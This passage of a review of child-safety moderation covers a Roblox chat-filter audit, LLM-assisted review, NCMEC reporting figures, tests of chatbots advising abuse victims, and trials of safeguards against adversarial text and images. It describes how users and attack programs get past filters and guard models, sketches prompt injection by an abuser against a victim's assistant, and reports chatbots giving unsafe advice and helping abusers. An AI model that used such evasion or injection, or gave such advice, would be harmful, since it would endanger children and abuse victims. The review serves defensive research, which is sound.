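Kaushik and colleagues also studied how users respond when the filter blocks their messages. They chose 94 users from those with at least seven masked messages and examined 12,612 messages. Most often, these users split blocked phrases over several lines. They also reworded phrases, changed the spelling, used code words, replaced letters with symbols, or tried one variant after another to learn what the filter would allow. In one exchange, a user asked for the phone number of a player who had just said they were young. The filter masked one message, and the user completed the request in two short fragments.

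Some workarounds were harmless in themselves. One user rearranged a sentence to tell other users their first name, which the filter had masked. The sample includes only people the filter often stopped, so it can show how users get round the filter but not how many try.

The audit cannot establish the filter's miss rate on Roblox, which is the share of harmful messages it lets through. The researchers did not know how many harmful messages had passed, because their own model missed more than a quarter of unsafe conversations, or how many the filter had stopped, because they could not see the words behind the hash signs. Even an exact rate for four games would not apply to a platform with millions of games and many private servers. Kaushik and colleagues call their findings a lower bound on how common unsafe chat is. That is fair for the conversations they confirmed by hand, but the model's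 raw counts could be too high, since 27% of the flagged cases they checked were harmless.

### The audit's recommendations

Kaushik and colleagues recommend that Roblox use simple pattern matching, with frequently updated lists of slang, to catch altered spellings, and save language models for harder problems such as grooming. They also recommend that the filter assess conversations instead of single messages. Checking every user's conversations this way would take too much computing, so they suggest using a slower, more capable model, perhaps with human moderators, for users whose messages the filter has already masked many times. They suggest that Roblox share these users' records across its games, so that someone blocked in one game would face stricter checks in the next.

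This would help with persistent offenders, because a small group of users accounts for most of the masked messages. But it relies on the existing filter to determine whom to watch. A child who swears a lot would reach the threshold, while a patient groomer who never types a forbidden word would not, nor would an offender who opens a new account. The last recommendation, better tools for reporting other users, could help identify some of the offenders missed this way. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that players have little faith in reporting because they see abusers carry on after the filter catches them, so they advise Roblox to show people that their reports have an effect.

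Help Net Security's news article on the audit, *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*, includes no response from Roblox. It reports that the company faces two child safety lawsuits, one from Los Angeles County.

### LLMs in a working review queue

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which Google tested an LLM as an assistant to its human reviewers. The model, PaLM 2, which Google has since replaced, worked on a queue of English posts that users had reported under more than 20 policies. Reviewers normally found about 90% of these reports to be wrong.

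For 30 days, the model classified a random sample of 2,700 reported items alongside the reviewers, without affecting any decision. At a setting that caught 95.1% of the violations, it could have removed 41.5% of the items from the queue, allowing the same staff to handle about 70% more reports. If a tenth of the items were violations, the model would have dismissed about 13 of them, along with some 1,100 harmless items. The 41.5%, which Thomas and colleagues present as a gain in reviewers' capacity, is an estimate, because the reviewers still judged every item.

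In a separate test, the model highlighted the words in each post that had led to its verdict. Reviewers who opted in judged over 500 items with this feature in two weeks, and Google compared these decisions with the ones they had made in the previous two weeks. Their recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no noticeable change in review time. The gains are large, but the reviewers had chosen to take part and there was no control group, so part of the improvement could come from practice or from easier posts in the second period.

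Using an LLM in a review queue is also comparatively safe, because users have already picked out the suspicious posts and a person checks whatever the model passes on. Neither test measured deliberate manipulation. Thomas and colleagues name prompt injection and padding (surrounding abuse with harmless text) as risks, and Yang and colleagues later found that padding helps abuse get past detectors.

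TikTok's live trials of its cascade provide newer evidence of benefit, with the platform acting against 41% more content. Meta's *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026) describes an LLM that looks for "signposting", harmless-looking adverts that Meta strongly suspects lead people to abuse material on other sites. Meta now examines where an advert leads as well as what it shows, and uses an AI agent to search its own defences for weaknesses.

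Mint's *Meta actioned 5.3 million child exploitation content pieces in India* reports that Meta acted against 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content worldwide between January and June 2026, and found more than 97% of them before a user reported them. This percentage covers all of Meta's detection methods. It leaves out abuse that nobody found, so it isn't a detection rate. Suppose a platform contains 1,000 abusive items. Its software finds 485, users report 15, and nobody notices the other 500. The platform can truthfully claim to have found 97% of the items it acted on before users reported them, although it missed half of the abuse.

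### Reports to NCMEC

US companies that become aware of suspected CSAM on their services must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which makes the reports available to police in the United States and abroad. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for that year, only about 170,000 of them from the public. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. But more than 10% of company reports contained too little information to work out where the offence had happened, so NCMEC could not send them to a local police force.

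The total number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse there is. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. In testimony to Congress, NCMEC's Yiota Souras explained that the total fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024 after Meta began to bundle related reports, such as those about a single viral meme. Changes in the law can also raise the total. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires companies to report the sexual enticement and trafficking of children as well as CSAM, and reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025.

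### A million withdrawn reports

More than a million of the 2025 reports came from one Amazon project. Before Amazon trains its AI models, it scans pictures and videos from the public web for copies of known CSAM. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) said the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" for this scan, which produced many false positives.

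After staff reviewed the 1,098,047 matches, Amazon (2026) reported in a letter to Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, that only 4,376 were CSAM. It withdrew the rest. The scan's precision was therefore 0.4%, lower than the 1.9% in the invented example of a platform where abuse is rare. The cause was the same, since almost everything on the public web is harmless. Generative AI did not cause the errors, because the software only compared hashes.

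The false reports probably did little direct harm to individuals, since they contained no information about suspects, but they distorted the public figures. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, and about three-quarters of them came from this scan. Excluding Amazon's submissions, NCMEC counted about 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse images.

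The problem was limited to this one scan. According to Amazon's summary for 2025, the company and its subsidiaries submitted 26,500 confirmed reports in total, so all 22,124 reports from outside the scan counted as confirmed. Amazon now has people check the matches from the web before it reports them.

### What investigators say about automated reports

Police complain more about reports that concern real users but contain too little information to investigate. According to Arab48's Arabic news report *تقارير الذكاء الاصطناعي من "ميتا" تربك تحقيقات استغلال الأطفال* (2026), a special agent testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta in early 2026 that his task force received many reports from the company but often could not use them. Another officer, speaking anonymously, said that reports to their department had doubled between 2024 and 2025. Many lacked the pictures, videos or messages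 that an investigation needs, and some described nothing criminal. NCMEC has no power to withhold such reports.

Automation can also slow down a good report. The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material* explains that NCMEC and US police need a warrant to open reported material that nobody at the company has looked at, which can take days or weeks. A company that saves staff time by skipping human review therefore takes up more of investigators' time.

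The special agent who testified belongs to a task force in the state that was suing Meta, and both officers described their experience without giving an error rate. However, NCMEC made similar complaints to Congress about more companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises them. TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation. Only 4% of the reports from the dating app Grindr contained any location. Police could not act on more than 80% of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback, though the summary doesn't give the number of reports.

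Meta (2026) disputes part of this account in its letter to Grassley. It admits that it sent many duplicate reports in mid-2025, after it began scanning more of Instagram, and says it has fixed the fault. But it also blames a coding error at NCMEC. In September 2025, the two organisations introduced a new category for less serious sexual messages, which NCMEC was supposed to keep out of the investigators' main queue. Because of the error, NCMEC sent them there anyway. Meta says that correcting this in January 2026 cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%. If so, much of what investigators received that winter was due to the routing error rather than to Meta's detectors. The error can't explain any increase before September 2025, because the category did not yet exist.

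The law also encourages companies to report too much. The REPORT Act increased the penalties for failing to report, so a cautious company will send doubtful cases. At the New Mexico trial, Meta's head of child safety policy blamed federal reporting rules for the large number of reports (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). The state later won a $942 million judgment, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice, but its claims concerned Meta's product design and deceptive statements rather than the quality of these reports.

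One dispute in Meta's letter concerns reports based on a classifier that estimates whether users who claim to be adults are really children. When Meta suspected that someone was exploiting such a user, it reported the case, but investigators told Meta that the reports did not explain why it believed the user was a child. Without that explanation, they could not persuade judges to authorise requests for further records. Meta has since added the user's profile text, at least 30 messages of conversation and an explanation of the technology to its reports.

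NCMEC wrote in August 2026 that all eight companies Grassley questioned had "significantly" improved their reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists the changes, which include fewer irrelevant reports from TikTok and longer chat extracts from Snapchat. It attributes the changes to Grassley's own inquiry and does not give the share of reports that police can now use.

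Roblox was one of the eight. NCMEC had complained that Roblox's reports on chats failed to identify the child victims, and that Roblox reported few cases of groups that push children into harming themselves, although the public reported many. Roblox has since trained its staff further and improved how it identifies victims. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, Roblox also told the committee that it was changing its reporting threshold to send fewer unusable reports. Roblox needs to watch whether a stricter threshold also holds back some useful reports, since it already reports few cases of a serious crime.

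### When a wrong flag closes an account

A false report is more dangerous when the flag also triggers a suspension, as it did for the Discord users who posted a picture that looked innocent. Amazon's million false matches came from public web data and identified no user, so nobody lost an account over them.

Meta says it removes exploitative content whatever the motive but may leave the account open if the person did not mean harm, for example if they were trying to raise awareness of abuse. Its moderators or software therefore have to judge intent, often from very little information. A single wrong decision could also lead Meta to remove every account a person has with the company. In early 2025, Meta's specialists removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualised comments or requests for sexual images, and then another 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to them, almost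 four for each original account. The totals don't show how many of the removals were justified.

Meta responds more mildly to weaker evidence. In 2025, its software identified about 400 million accounts that had shown potentially suspicious behaviour, such as repeated searches for certain terms. Most of them probably did not belong to people who wanted to abuse children. Meta limits these accounts' contact with teenagers and disables only those that show several such signs. An innocent adult may never notice the limit, but can lose years of messages and photographs if their account is disabled.

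Wrongful suspensions are hard for outsiders to confirm. The user has usually lost access to the account, and keeping a copy of the disputed picture as evidence could get them into worse trouble if the picture turned out to be illegal. Outsiders can normally confirm a wrongful suspension only if the platform or the police disclose what the picture showed.

### Comparing operators' figures with outside audits

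Operators' figures can look reassuring while an outside audit of a similar system looks alarming, and both may be accurate. The percentages describe different things:

| Published figure | Share of what | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaushik and colleagues: 73% unsafe | Flagged Roblox conversations that people then read | Conversations that the LLM did not flag |
| Thomas and colleagues: 95.1% recall | Violations among posts that users had reported | Violations that nobody reported |
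| Mint, on Meta: over 97% found before users reported them | Content that Meta acted against | Content that nobody found |
| NCMEC: over 10% without a usable location | Reports from companies | Whether the material was illegal |
| Amazon: 99.6% false positives | Matches in one scan of web data | CSAM that the scan missed |

The units also differ. Kaushik and colleagues counted conversations, Meta counts pieces of content, and NCMEC counts reports, each of which may contain many files. Two organisations may also label the same files differently. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 of their reported images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff marked more than 158,000.

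Operators also do not always have a reliable standard for measuring a model's errors. Thomas and colleagues tested their model on stored comments, using the decisions of Google's human reviewers as the correct answers. They then reread 100 hate-speech comments on which the model and the reviewers had disagreed. They sided with the model in 49% of cases and with the reviewers in 43%, and lacked the context to decide the rest. An outsider who interpreted the rules differently would get yet another error rate for the same model.

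A fair comparison would need a random sample of everything users wrote, including what the filter blocked, labelled by people who don't know what the filter decided. Majumdar and colleagues came close to this on Bluesky, where posts are public, but only about 27 of their 1,000 random posts were unsafe. If 1 chat message in 1,000 were harmful, a sample would need about 100,000 messages to contain 100 harmful ones. Kaushik and colleagues labelled almost that many by hand to choose their model, so a small team could do this work. But Roblox would have to give the team the words its filter replaced with hash signs, and many of those words are children's names, addresses and phone numbers.

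## Tests of assistants that advise victims of abuse

People whom platforms fail to protect may ask a chatbot what to do next. A person in danger may act on bad advice before anyone else has seen it, whereas a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake.

Most tests of assistants' advice to victims deal with technology-facilitated abuse, in which someone uses technology to monitor, harass or control another person, often a current or former partner. The abuser may put spyware on the victim's phone, log in to an account they share or hide a location tracker in the victim's car. Specialised help is scarce. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) say they know of only three US clinics for such cases, although they cite research in which more than 85% of domestic violence workers had met clients with this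 problem.

### An attacker inside the home

Ordinary security advice assumes the attacker is a stranger who has to get past a password or a locked screen. An abusive partner may have watched the victim type the password. He can answer her security questions because he knows the name of her first pet, and a login code sent to a shared tablet reaches him too. Encrypted messaging doesn't stop him from reading her messages if he can unlock her phone.

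An abuser may be able to read a victim's conversations with a chatbot, because many chatbots save them in the user's account, where anyone who is logged in can open them. A search history might show that she looked up shelters, but a conversation could show which shelter she chose and which day she plans to leave.

In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), ten participants worried about how much intimate detail chatbots collect, and six recognised that the authorities might obtain conversations by subpoena. They were discussing reproductive health, so the study doesn't show how often abusers read a victim's chats. A partner with access to a victim's phone could read her chats much more easily than someone could extract private text from a trained model.

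### How experts rated the answers

Prakash and colleagues collected questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora, and selected 193 that covered 17 types of abuse and 28 means of committing it. In 139 of them, a victim wanted help, and the other 54 appeared to come from abusers.

The researchers put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots made for victims of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Ruth runs on Claude, and the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends it. Aimee runs on GPT. The researchers told the two general models to put the victim's safety first, because simpler prompts had often produced answers that ignored it. A victim who just types her question might therefore get worse advice from them than the test suggests.

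Two researchers compared the answers with trusted sources, such as guides from victim support organisations. They rated accuracy (whether the information was correct and relevant), completeness (whether anything necessary was missing) and safety (whether following the answer could endanger the victim). They rated all 139 of GPT-4o's answers to victims but only 43 from each of the other systems, because those answers contained no new kinds of error.

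Of these 268 answers, 86% fell short on at least one criterion, according to the paper's results section (its introduction gives 81%). GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 54%, and Aimee the highest, at 74%. Ruth's answers were safer than Claude's, but otherwise the specialised chatbots did no better than the general ones.

Many of the "unsafe" answers gave ordinary advice but left out a necessary warning. The raters noted 88 times that an answer did not warn the victim against alerting the abuser before she had collected evidence, and 80 times that it did not mention that a change could make him more violent. Other advice was useless. The systems recommended VPNs, which hide a user's internet address, against spyware and account hijacking, and suggested securing the home Wi-Fi when the abuser lived in the home.

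The accuracy ratings are less certain than the safety ratings, on which the two researchers agreed well. Both rated the same 30 answers to check their consistency, and they judged every one completely accurate. But in the full results, even GPT-4o, the most accurate system, had flaws in 44% of its answers. At that rate, about 13 of the 30 should have had flaws, so either the sample was unusual or the raters became stricter later.

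Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse how confident they would feel about following the answers. Aimee gave the most unsafe answers but received the highest confidence ratings and the lowest difficulty ratings. Participants rated flawless and flawed answers about equally, though the comparison included only 22 flawless ones. Victims may therefore be unable to tell which advice is unsafe. Participants did notice some risks, and mentioned the fear of escalation 72 times in their comments. One said that getting her own phone plan would be difficult while her spouse paid the bills, and could start an argument about why she wanted one.

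### Sound security advice can be unsafe

In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with other places where victims look for help. They extracted 2,797 questions from ten years of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking, then collected Google results and the forum's replies. In September 2025, they put 50 of the questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for victims of domestic violence, Ruth and HopeChat.

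The main finding is that technically correct advice can still put the victim in danger. For instance, blocking a harasser is a standard response to unwanted messages, but it may provoke him or cut off evidence. The researchers labelled an answer "damaging guidance" if it recommended such a step without considering the consequences, even if everything else in it was right.

| Source of advice | Answers rated | Damaging guidance | Fully correct and complete |
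| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant web pages | 236 | 17.3% | 7.8% |
| Relevant Reddit threads | 30 | 13.3% | 0% |
| Five chatbots | 250 | 19.6% | 16.8% |

These figures don't show that chatbots are the most dangerous source. The Reddit rate comes from only four threads, and the difference between chatbots and web pages could easily be chance. The researchers also excluded irrelevant pages and threads but kept every chatbot answer. Reddit users had replied to the full post, but the chatbots received only a short question taken from it, which may not have mentioned that the victim lived with the abuser.

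How the advice is presented may matter more. Only 11% of the relevant web pages gave steps a victim could follow directly, compared with 46% to 88% of answers from the three general chatbots. Someone who gets harmful advice from a chatbot is therefore more likely to get instructions for carrying it out than someone who gets it from a web page. For example, Claude, GPT and Ruth advised victims to unblock an abuser on Facebook to recover old messages, without accounting for the risk of renewed contact.

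The 19.6% is well below the 54% to 74% of answers that Prakash and colleagues found unsafe, but the two teams used different standards. Tabassum and colleagues called an answer "damaging" only if it made a harmful recommendation, while Prakash and colleagues also marked an answer unsafe if it lacked a warning. Tabassum and colleagues separately rated whether answers took account of risks such as escalation, and 44% of Ruth's answers did not.

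HopeChat made fewer unsafe recommendations, partly because it avoided specific advice. More than half of its answers contained no substantive technical guidance, and it turned away questions about stalking and harassment that didn't mention domestic violence. In one answer, it put the blame on the victim by suggesting that an ex-partner might find her new account if she hadn't protected her privacy. General chatbots made similar mistakes. When a victim asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude first suggested that feeling watched might be a symptom of a mental health condition, and only then addressed the danger.

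### Removing spyware

Suppose a woman's partner keeps mentioning things she has only written in private messages. She suspects spyware and asks a chatbot how to get rid of it. The usual instructions would suit someone whose phone a stranger had infected, but each step carries a risk for her. The table combines warnings from both teams:

| Usual step | What can go wrong | Safer approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
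| Look for help on the phone | The spyware may show him the question | Use a device he can't access, such as a library computer |
| Remove the spyware at once | He notices that his access has ended, and evidence may disappear | First decide how to preserve evidence and what to do if he reacts |
| Reset the phone | Some spyware can survive if someone has removed the phone's built-in protections | Check for this before relying on the reset |
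| Restore a full backup | The spyware may return with the apps | Restore photos and contacts but not apps |
| Change passwords | The spyware may record the new ones | Change them on a safe device |

Leaving the spyware in place is also dangerous, because the abuser can keep following the victim's plans. When to remove it depends on whether she lives with him, whether he has been violent and whether she wants to go to the police, so a chatbot would have to ask about these. It should also ask why she suspects spyware. Prakash and colleagues found that chatbots listed static on calls and strange texts as signs of spyware, but the researchers' experience in clinics doesn't support this. They consider an abuser's unusually detailed knowledge of the victim's phone activity a better clue, which none of the four chatbots mentioned.

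Newer models make the same mistake. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security. On a question about removing spyware, most models gave technical instructions without warning that removing it suddenly could trigger physical violence. One model advised a victim hiding from an abuser to wear a disguise to a shop, claiming that abusers rarely go to shops at midday.

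The models nevertheless scored 82% on average. Experts had written a list of criteria for each question, and an answer earned points for each helpful statement it included and each harmful one it avoided. An answer can therefore score well without the most important warning. If a question is worth 25 points and that warning is worth 5, an answer that omits it can still score 80%. Some dangerous answers may therefore have scored higher than the 14% of answers that fell below 65%.

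Waiting for newer models may not solve the problem. Scores changed by only a few points in either direction between versions of the same model, except in Alibaba's Qwen family, where the newer version scored 16 points higher.

### When the abuser asks

An assistant that answers victims' questions about spyware also has to handle questions from abusers who want to use spyware. Prakash and colleagues found that all four systems they tested could help abusers. The chatbots Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from abusers, but the researchers rated only a small sample of their answers, so this probably means four questions out of six. A question's wording may not reveal who is asking. Parental control apps and stalking software can do much the same things, and the models tended to recommend parental control apps as legitimate because app stores permit them.

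Abusers can also ask a chatbot to help them justify what they do. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) sent each of six systems 1,600 requests to write justifications for digital abuse, including tracking a woman or sharing intimate images of her. Mistral Small, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 Next and DeepSeek Chat refused fewer than 1% of the requests, while ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most.

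Lyu and colleagues then compared pairs of requests that differed only in whether they called the victim a partner or someone the writer hardly knew. ChatGPT was 4.4 times as likely to comply when the victim was called a partner, and Claude was 10.8 times as likely. The researchers had chosen many situations in which the models had complied before, so the ratios don't describe ordinary use. Claude complied with only 3.4% of the requests in the main test, and usually added a warning when it did. Still, a model that is more lenient about abuse within a relationship is poorly suited to advising people whose partners abuse them.

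### Recognising risk to children

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models recognise a risk to a child before the harm is obvious. Its 500 synthetic prompts cover twelve areas of risk. In four areas, the user is a child who may be treating the chatbot as a friend or therapist. In the other eight, someone wants help to exploit a child, for example by grooming or impersonation. A response fails if it makes the risk worse, even if it contains nothing explicit.

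Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 overall but still failed on 47% of the prompts about online grooming and child exploitation. Claude Fable 5 almost never failed in several of the areas involving exploiters but failed on 26% of the prompts in which a child used it in place of a therapist, which suggests that refusing to help an exploiter is easier than responding well to a distressed child.

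Three LLMs graded the responses on a scale from 1 to 5, and any weighted average of 1.7 or more counted as a failure, so the failure rates include fairly mild lapses. Claude Opus 4.6's grades made up 70% of the average, which could favour other Claude models. However, the graders agreed with parents' judgements about as well as parents agreed with each other.

CAREBench is much less informative about whether a model helps a child. As a check, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues graded an imaginary model that answered every prompt with a one-sentence refusal, and the graders accepted 99.9% of its responses. A refusal is a good answer to a groomer, but a child who describes suicidal thoughts needs to hear where to get help. The benchmark also has no category for children who say that an adult is grooming them and ask what to do. A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that a model is suitable for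 a children's helpline.

### Safeguards for people in danger

Tabassum and colleagues recommend that assistants start with low-risk, reversible steps. Before suggesting that a victim delete an account, reset a phone, remove a tracker or block someone, an assistant should explain the possible consequences. It should also ask her to consider whether the abuser is monitoring the device and whether she needs evidence. These questions are part of safety planning, in which a victim decides in advance what to do, where to go and whom to call if the abuser becomes violent.

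Warnings can also make an answer too long to use. Participants in the survey by Prakash and colleagues called answers overwhelming 71 times, and 41 of those comments were about Ruth, which puts a standard introduction before each answer. Prakash and colleagues therefore suggest warnings specific to the question, though they haven't tested them. They also propose that models search a vetted collection of advice before answering, or be trained on answers that experts have corrected.

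A quick-exit button replaces the page with a harmless one. This helps if the abuser walks into the room, but it doesn't stop spyware from recording the screen, and the original page may remain in the browser's history. A service can also keep minimal logs, for instance by deleting each conversation when it ends. An abuser who later opens the victim's account then finds no conversations, although he may wonder why the history is empty. Deletion also removes a record the victim might have needed and leaves the service unable to find out what its chatbot told her.

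A trained person can take over when a case is too complicated or urgent for a chatbot. In the test by Tabassum and colleagues, the chatbots seldom referred victims to specialised services. Most answers gave no support information, and the rest often pointed to reading material rather than a hotline, shelter or lawyer. The handover also needs care, because a helpline could call back while the abuser is holding the phone. None of these studies measured whether the safeguards make victims safer.

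### Bad advice and deliberate attacks

Microsoft's red team distinguishes people who deliberately make a system produce harmful content from those who receive it by accident. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) consider the accidental case probably worse and complain that most safety research concentrates on deliberate attacks. The team has posed as distressed users in long conversations with chatbots, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm, but the paper doesn't report the results.

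Research on victims of partner abuse has the opposite gap. Prakash, Tabassum, Meiklejohn and their colleagues mainly measured bad advice given to people who asked honest questions. Lyu and colleagues, and the CAREBench prompts about exploiters, tested whether a model helps someone who wants to harm another person. None of these studies tested attacks by an abuser on the assistant his victim is using.

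An abuser with access to a victim's logged-in account could ask the assistant what she has been discussing. If the assistant remembers facts between conversations, he could tell it that the danger has passed, so that it stops warning her. He could also hide an instruction to the AI in a threatening message, expecting her to paste it into the chat and ask whether she should be worried. This would be prompt injection against the victim's assistant instead of a platform's moderator.

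Researchers could test these assistants without involving real victims. Two researchers could play a victim and an abuser, using test accounts and a shared phone, and record how often the abuser discovers the escape plan or changes the advice. They could then repeat the test with quick exit, minimal logs or other safeguards to find out which work against someone who knows the password.

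## Trials of technical safeguards

Attackers who know how a defence works are harder to stop, just as an abusive partner who knows the password is harder to stop than a stranger. Fixed tests of safeguards don't account for this, because researchers run the same stored attacks on a system before and after adding a defence. In adaptive tests, the attacker knows about the defence and searches for a way past it.

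The two kinds of test can give opposite results. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a filter that rejects text to which an LLM assigns a low probability, such as gibberish. The filter blocked all 100 harmful requests that ended in the same stored string of gibberish, but none of the 100 that an attack program had surrounded with fluent sentences. A fixed test is still useful for checking whether a defence stops a known method, since many abusers only copy known methods, but it can't show how long the defence will last once attackers learn of it.

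Defences may also block harmless content, delay decisions or require more computing and staff. A trial that ignores these drawbacks can make almost any defence look good, since a system that blocks everything stops every attack.

### Cleaning and rendering text before review

The defence that needs the least computing is to clean a post before a model processes it. Software can remove colours and bold type, replace unusual characters with ordinary letters and close up odd spacing. Yang and colleagues, whose formatted messages got past thirteen moderation systems, consider this only a partial remedy. Even if a platform ignored colour and similar formatting, the researchers could still use a disguise that about 80% of readers recognised. They give no detection rates for cleaned text, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

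Cleaning can make hidden threats harder to detect if the platform applies it only to the copy that the model reads, because it removes formatting that still makes the threat stand out to readers. To avoid this, the platform would have to publish the cleaned version, which would remove bold type and colour from everyone's posts. Replacing unusual characters can also damage honest posts, because a letter that looks like a disguise in English may be normal spelling in another language.

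Another option is to convert the post into an image of what readers will see and give it to a model that can read images. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 models on offensive Chinese text with altered characters. All the models received the text itself, and those that accept images also received it as an image. Across 176,916 comparisons between original and disguised versions, the disguises made moderation less accurate. Characters from other scripts were especially hard for models to handle as text, which suggests that images may help with that disguise. Altering the key words reduced accuracy more than altering the words around them, and altering the whole text reduced it the most.

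Rendering text also exposes the platform to the weaknesses of image models. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested image-screening services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI on 1,000 pornographic pictures. Of the pictures each service had flagged before editing, one simple colour change got 44% past Amazon's service, 6% past Google's and 8% past OpenAI's. Two other colour changes succeeded less than 5% of the time. In a wider test of OpenAI's service, memes that combine words and pictures were among the most vulnerable material, so rendered text may also be vulnerable.

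An attacker can make such an edit for free, but a platform that checks several versions of every picture has to pay for each check. Alecci and colleagues recommend using these services as one layer among several, though they tested the services one at a time.

A platform could also change the score threshold at which it acts. Yang and colleagues tried different thresholds for Google's Perspective and Microsoft's Azure service. Even the best thresholds gave little protection against the formatted messages, and more extreme ones made the detectors much less accurate on an equal mix of toxic and harmless text.

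### Repairing toxicity classifiers

Developers can also change the classifier itself. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) compared three ways of repairing toxicity classifiers built on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. An attack program with full access to each classifier replaced words in a comment until the classification changed. The unrepaired classifiers misclassified almost all of the altered comments.

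One repair disables some of the model's attention heads, the components that control how much the words in a text influence one another. Each of these models has 144. The researchers switched off one head at a time, then disabled the two whose removal most improved results on the attacked comments. This requires no retraining. Another repair, adversarial training, alters the numbers that represent each word while the classifier learns, so that small changes affect it less. The remaining repair adds attacked comments with correct labels to the training data.

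The researchers used two collections. Jigsaw contains comments that people wrote on Wikipedia, and ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on ordinary text and the second is accuracy on attacked text:

| Classifier and collection | No repair | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Attacks added to training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
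| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 66.0% | 95.0% / 42.7% | 88.7% / 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 73.1% | 94.9% / 69.0% | 83.6% / 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0.2% | 81.4% / 29.1% | 83.2% / 35.0% | 82.9% / 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0.0% | 85.5% / 29.8% | 86.9% / 38.7% | 86.5% / 58.9% |

On Jigsaw, switching off two heads appears to repair the classifier with almost no loss of accuracy, but this is largely because only 583 of the 7,400 test comments were toxic. A classifier that called every comment harmless would score 92.1% on ordinary text. The attack program changed BERT's verdict on 5,026 comments, of which at most 583 can have been toxic, so at least 88% were harmless comments that the program had altered until BERT flagged them. Calling everything harmless would get all of these right and beat every repair of BERT in the Jigsaw test. The same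 is true of RoBERTa, for which at least 76% of the comments with changed verdicts were harmless. These results are therefore little evidence of whether a repaired classifier catches disguised abuse.

In another of the paper's tests, switching off RoBERTa's two heads reduced accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when 10% of the Jigsaw comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. These figures imply that the repaired classifier missed about 41 more of every 100 toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 3 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. Missing that many more toxic comments is a serious drawback in an abuse detector, and overall accuracy barely reflects it when abuse is rare.

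The ToxiGen results are more informative because about half of those texts were toxic. Adding attacks to the training data worked best there, but it raised accuracy on attacked text to only 45% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, with no loss on ordinary text. On Jigsaw, the same method lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa, so developers can't assume that it will preserve accuracy on a new platform.

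Adversarial training was unstable on Jigsaw. The table gives results from the best round, but one more round cut BERT's accuracy on attacked comments from 42.7% to 10.9%, and RoBERTa's from 69.0% to 12.4%. A developer who didn't test the classifier after every round could easily deploy a much weaker one.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried their method on Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 1,024 attention heads. Switching off one head raised its accuracy on attacked ToxiGen texts by 37 points. The paper's abstract says the method lowers ordinary accuracy by no more than 0.6 points, but its limitations section says the researchers had not yet measured this drop for Llama Guard 2.

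These tests all used fixed texts that had fooled the classifiers before the repair. Heads that the researchers chose using half of the attacks worked about equally well on the other half, so the repair doesn't depend on particular comments, but both halves came from the same attack program. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) retrained a guard model and reduced attack success from 75% to under 2% on a prepared list of attack types. An adaptive search still beat the retrained model on 47 of 50 items.

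### Why layers that fail together add little

Platforms combine defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of abusive messages, and a message gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, get through. But two filters that learned from similar data will often miss the same messages. For two filters with the same miss rate *p*, and a correlation *r* between their misses, the share that both miss is:

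joint miss rate = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

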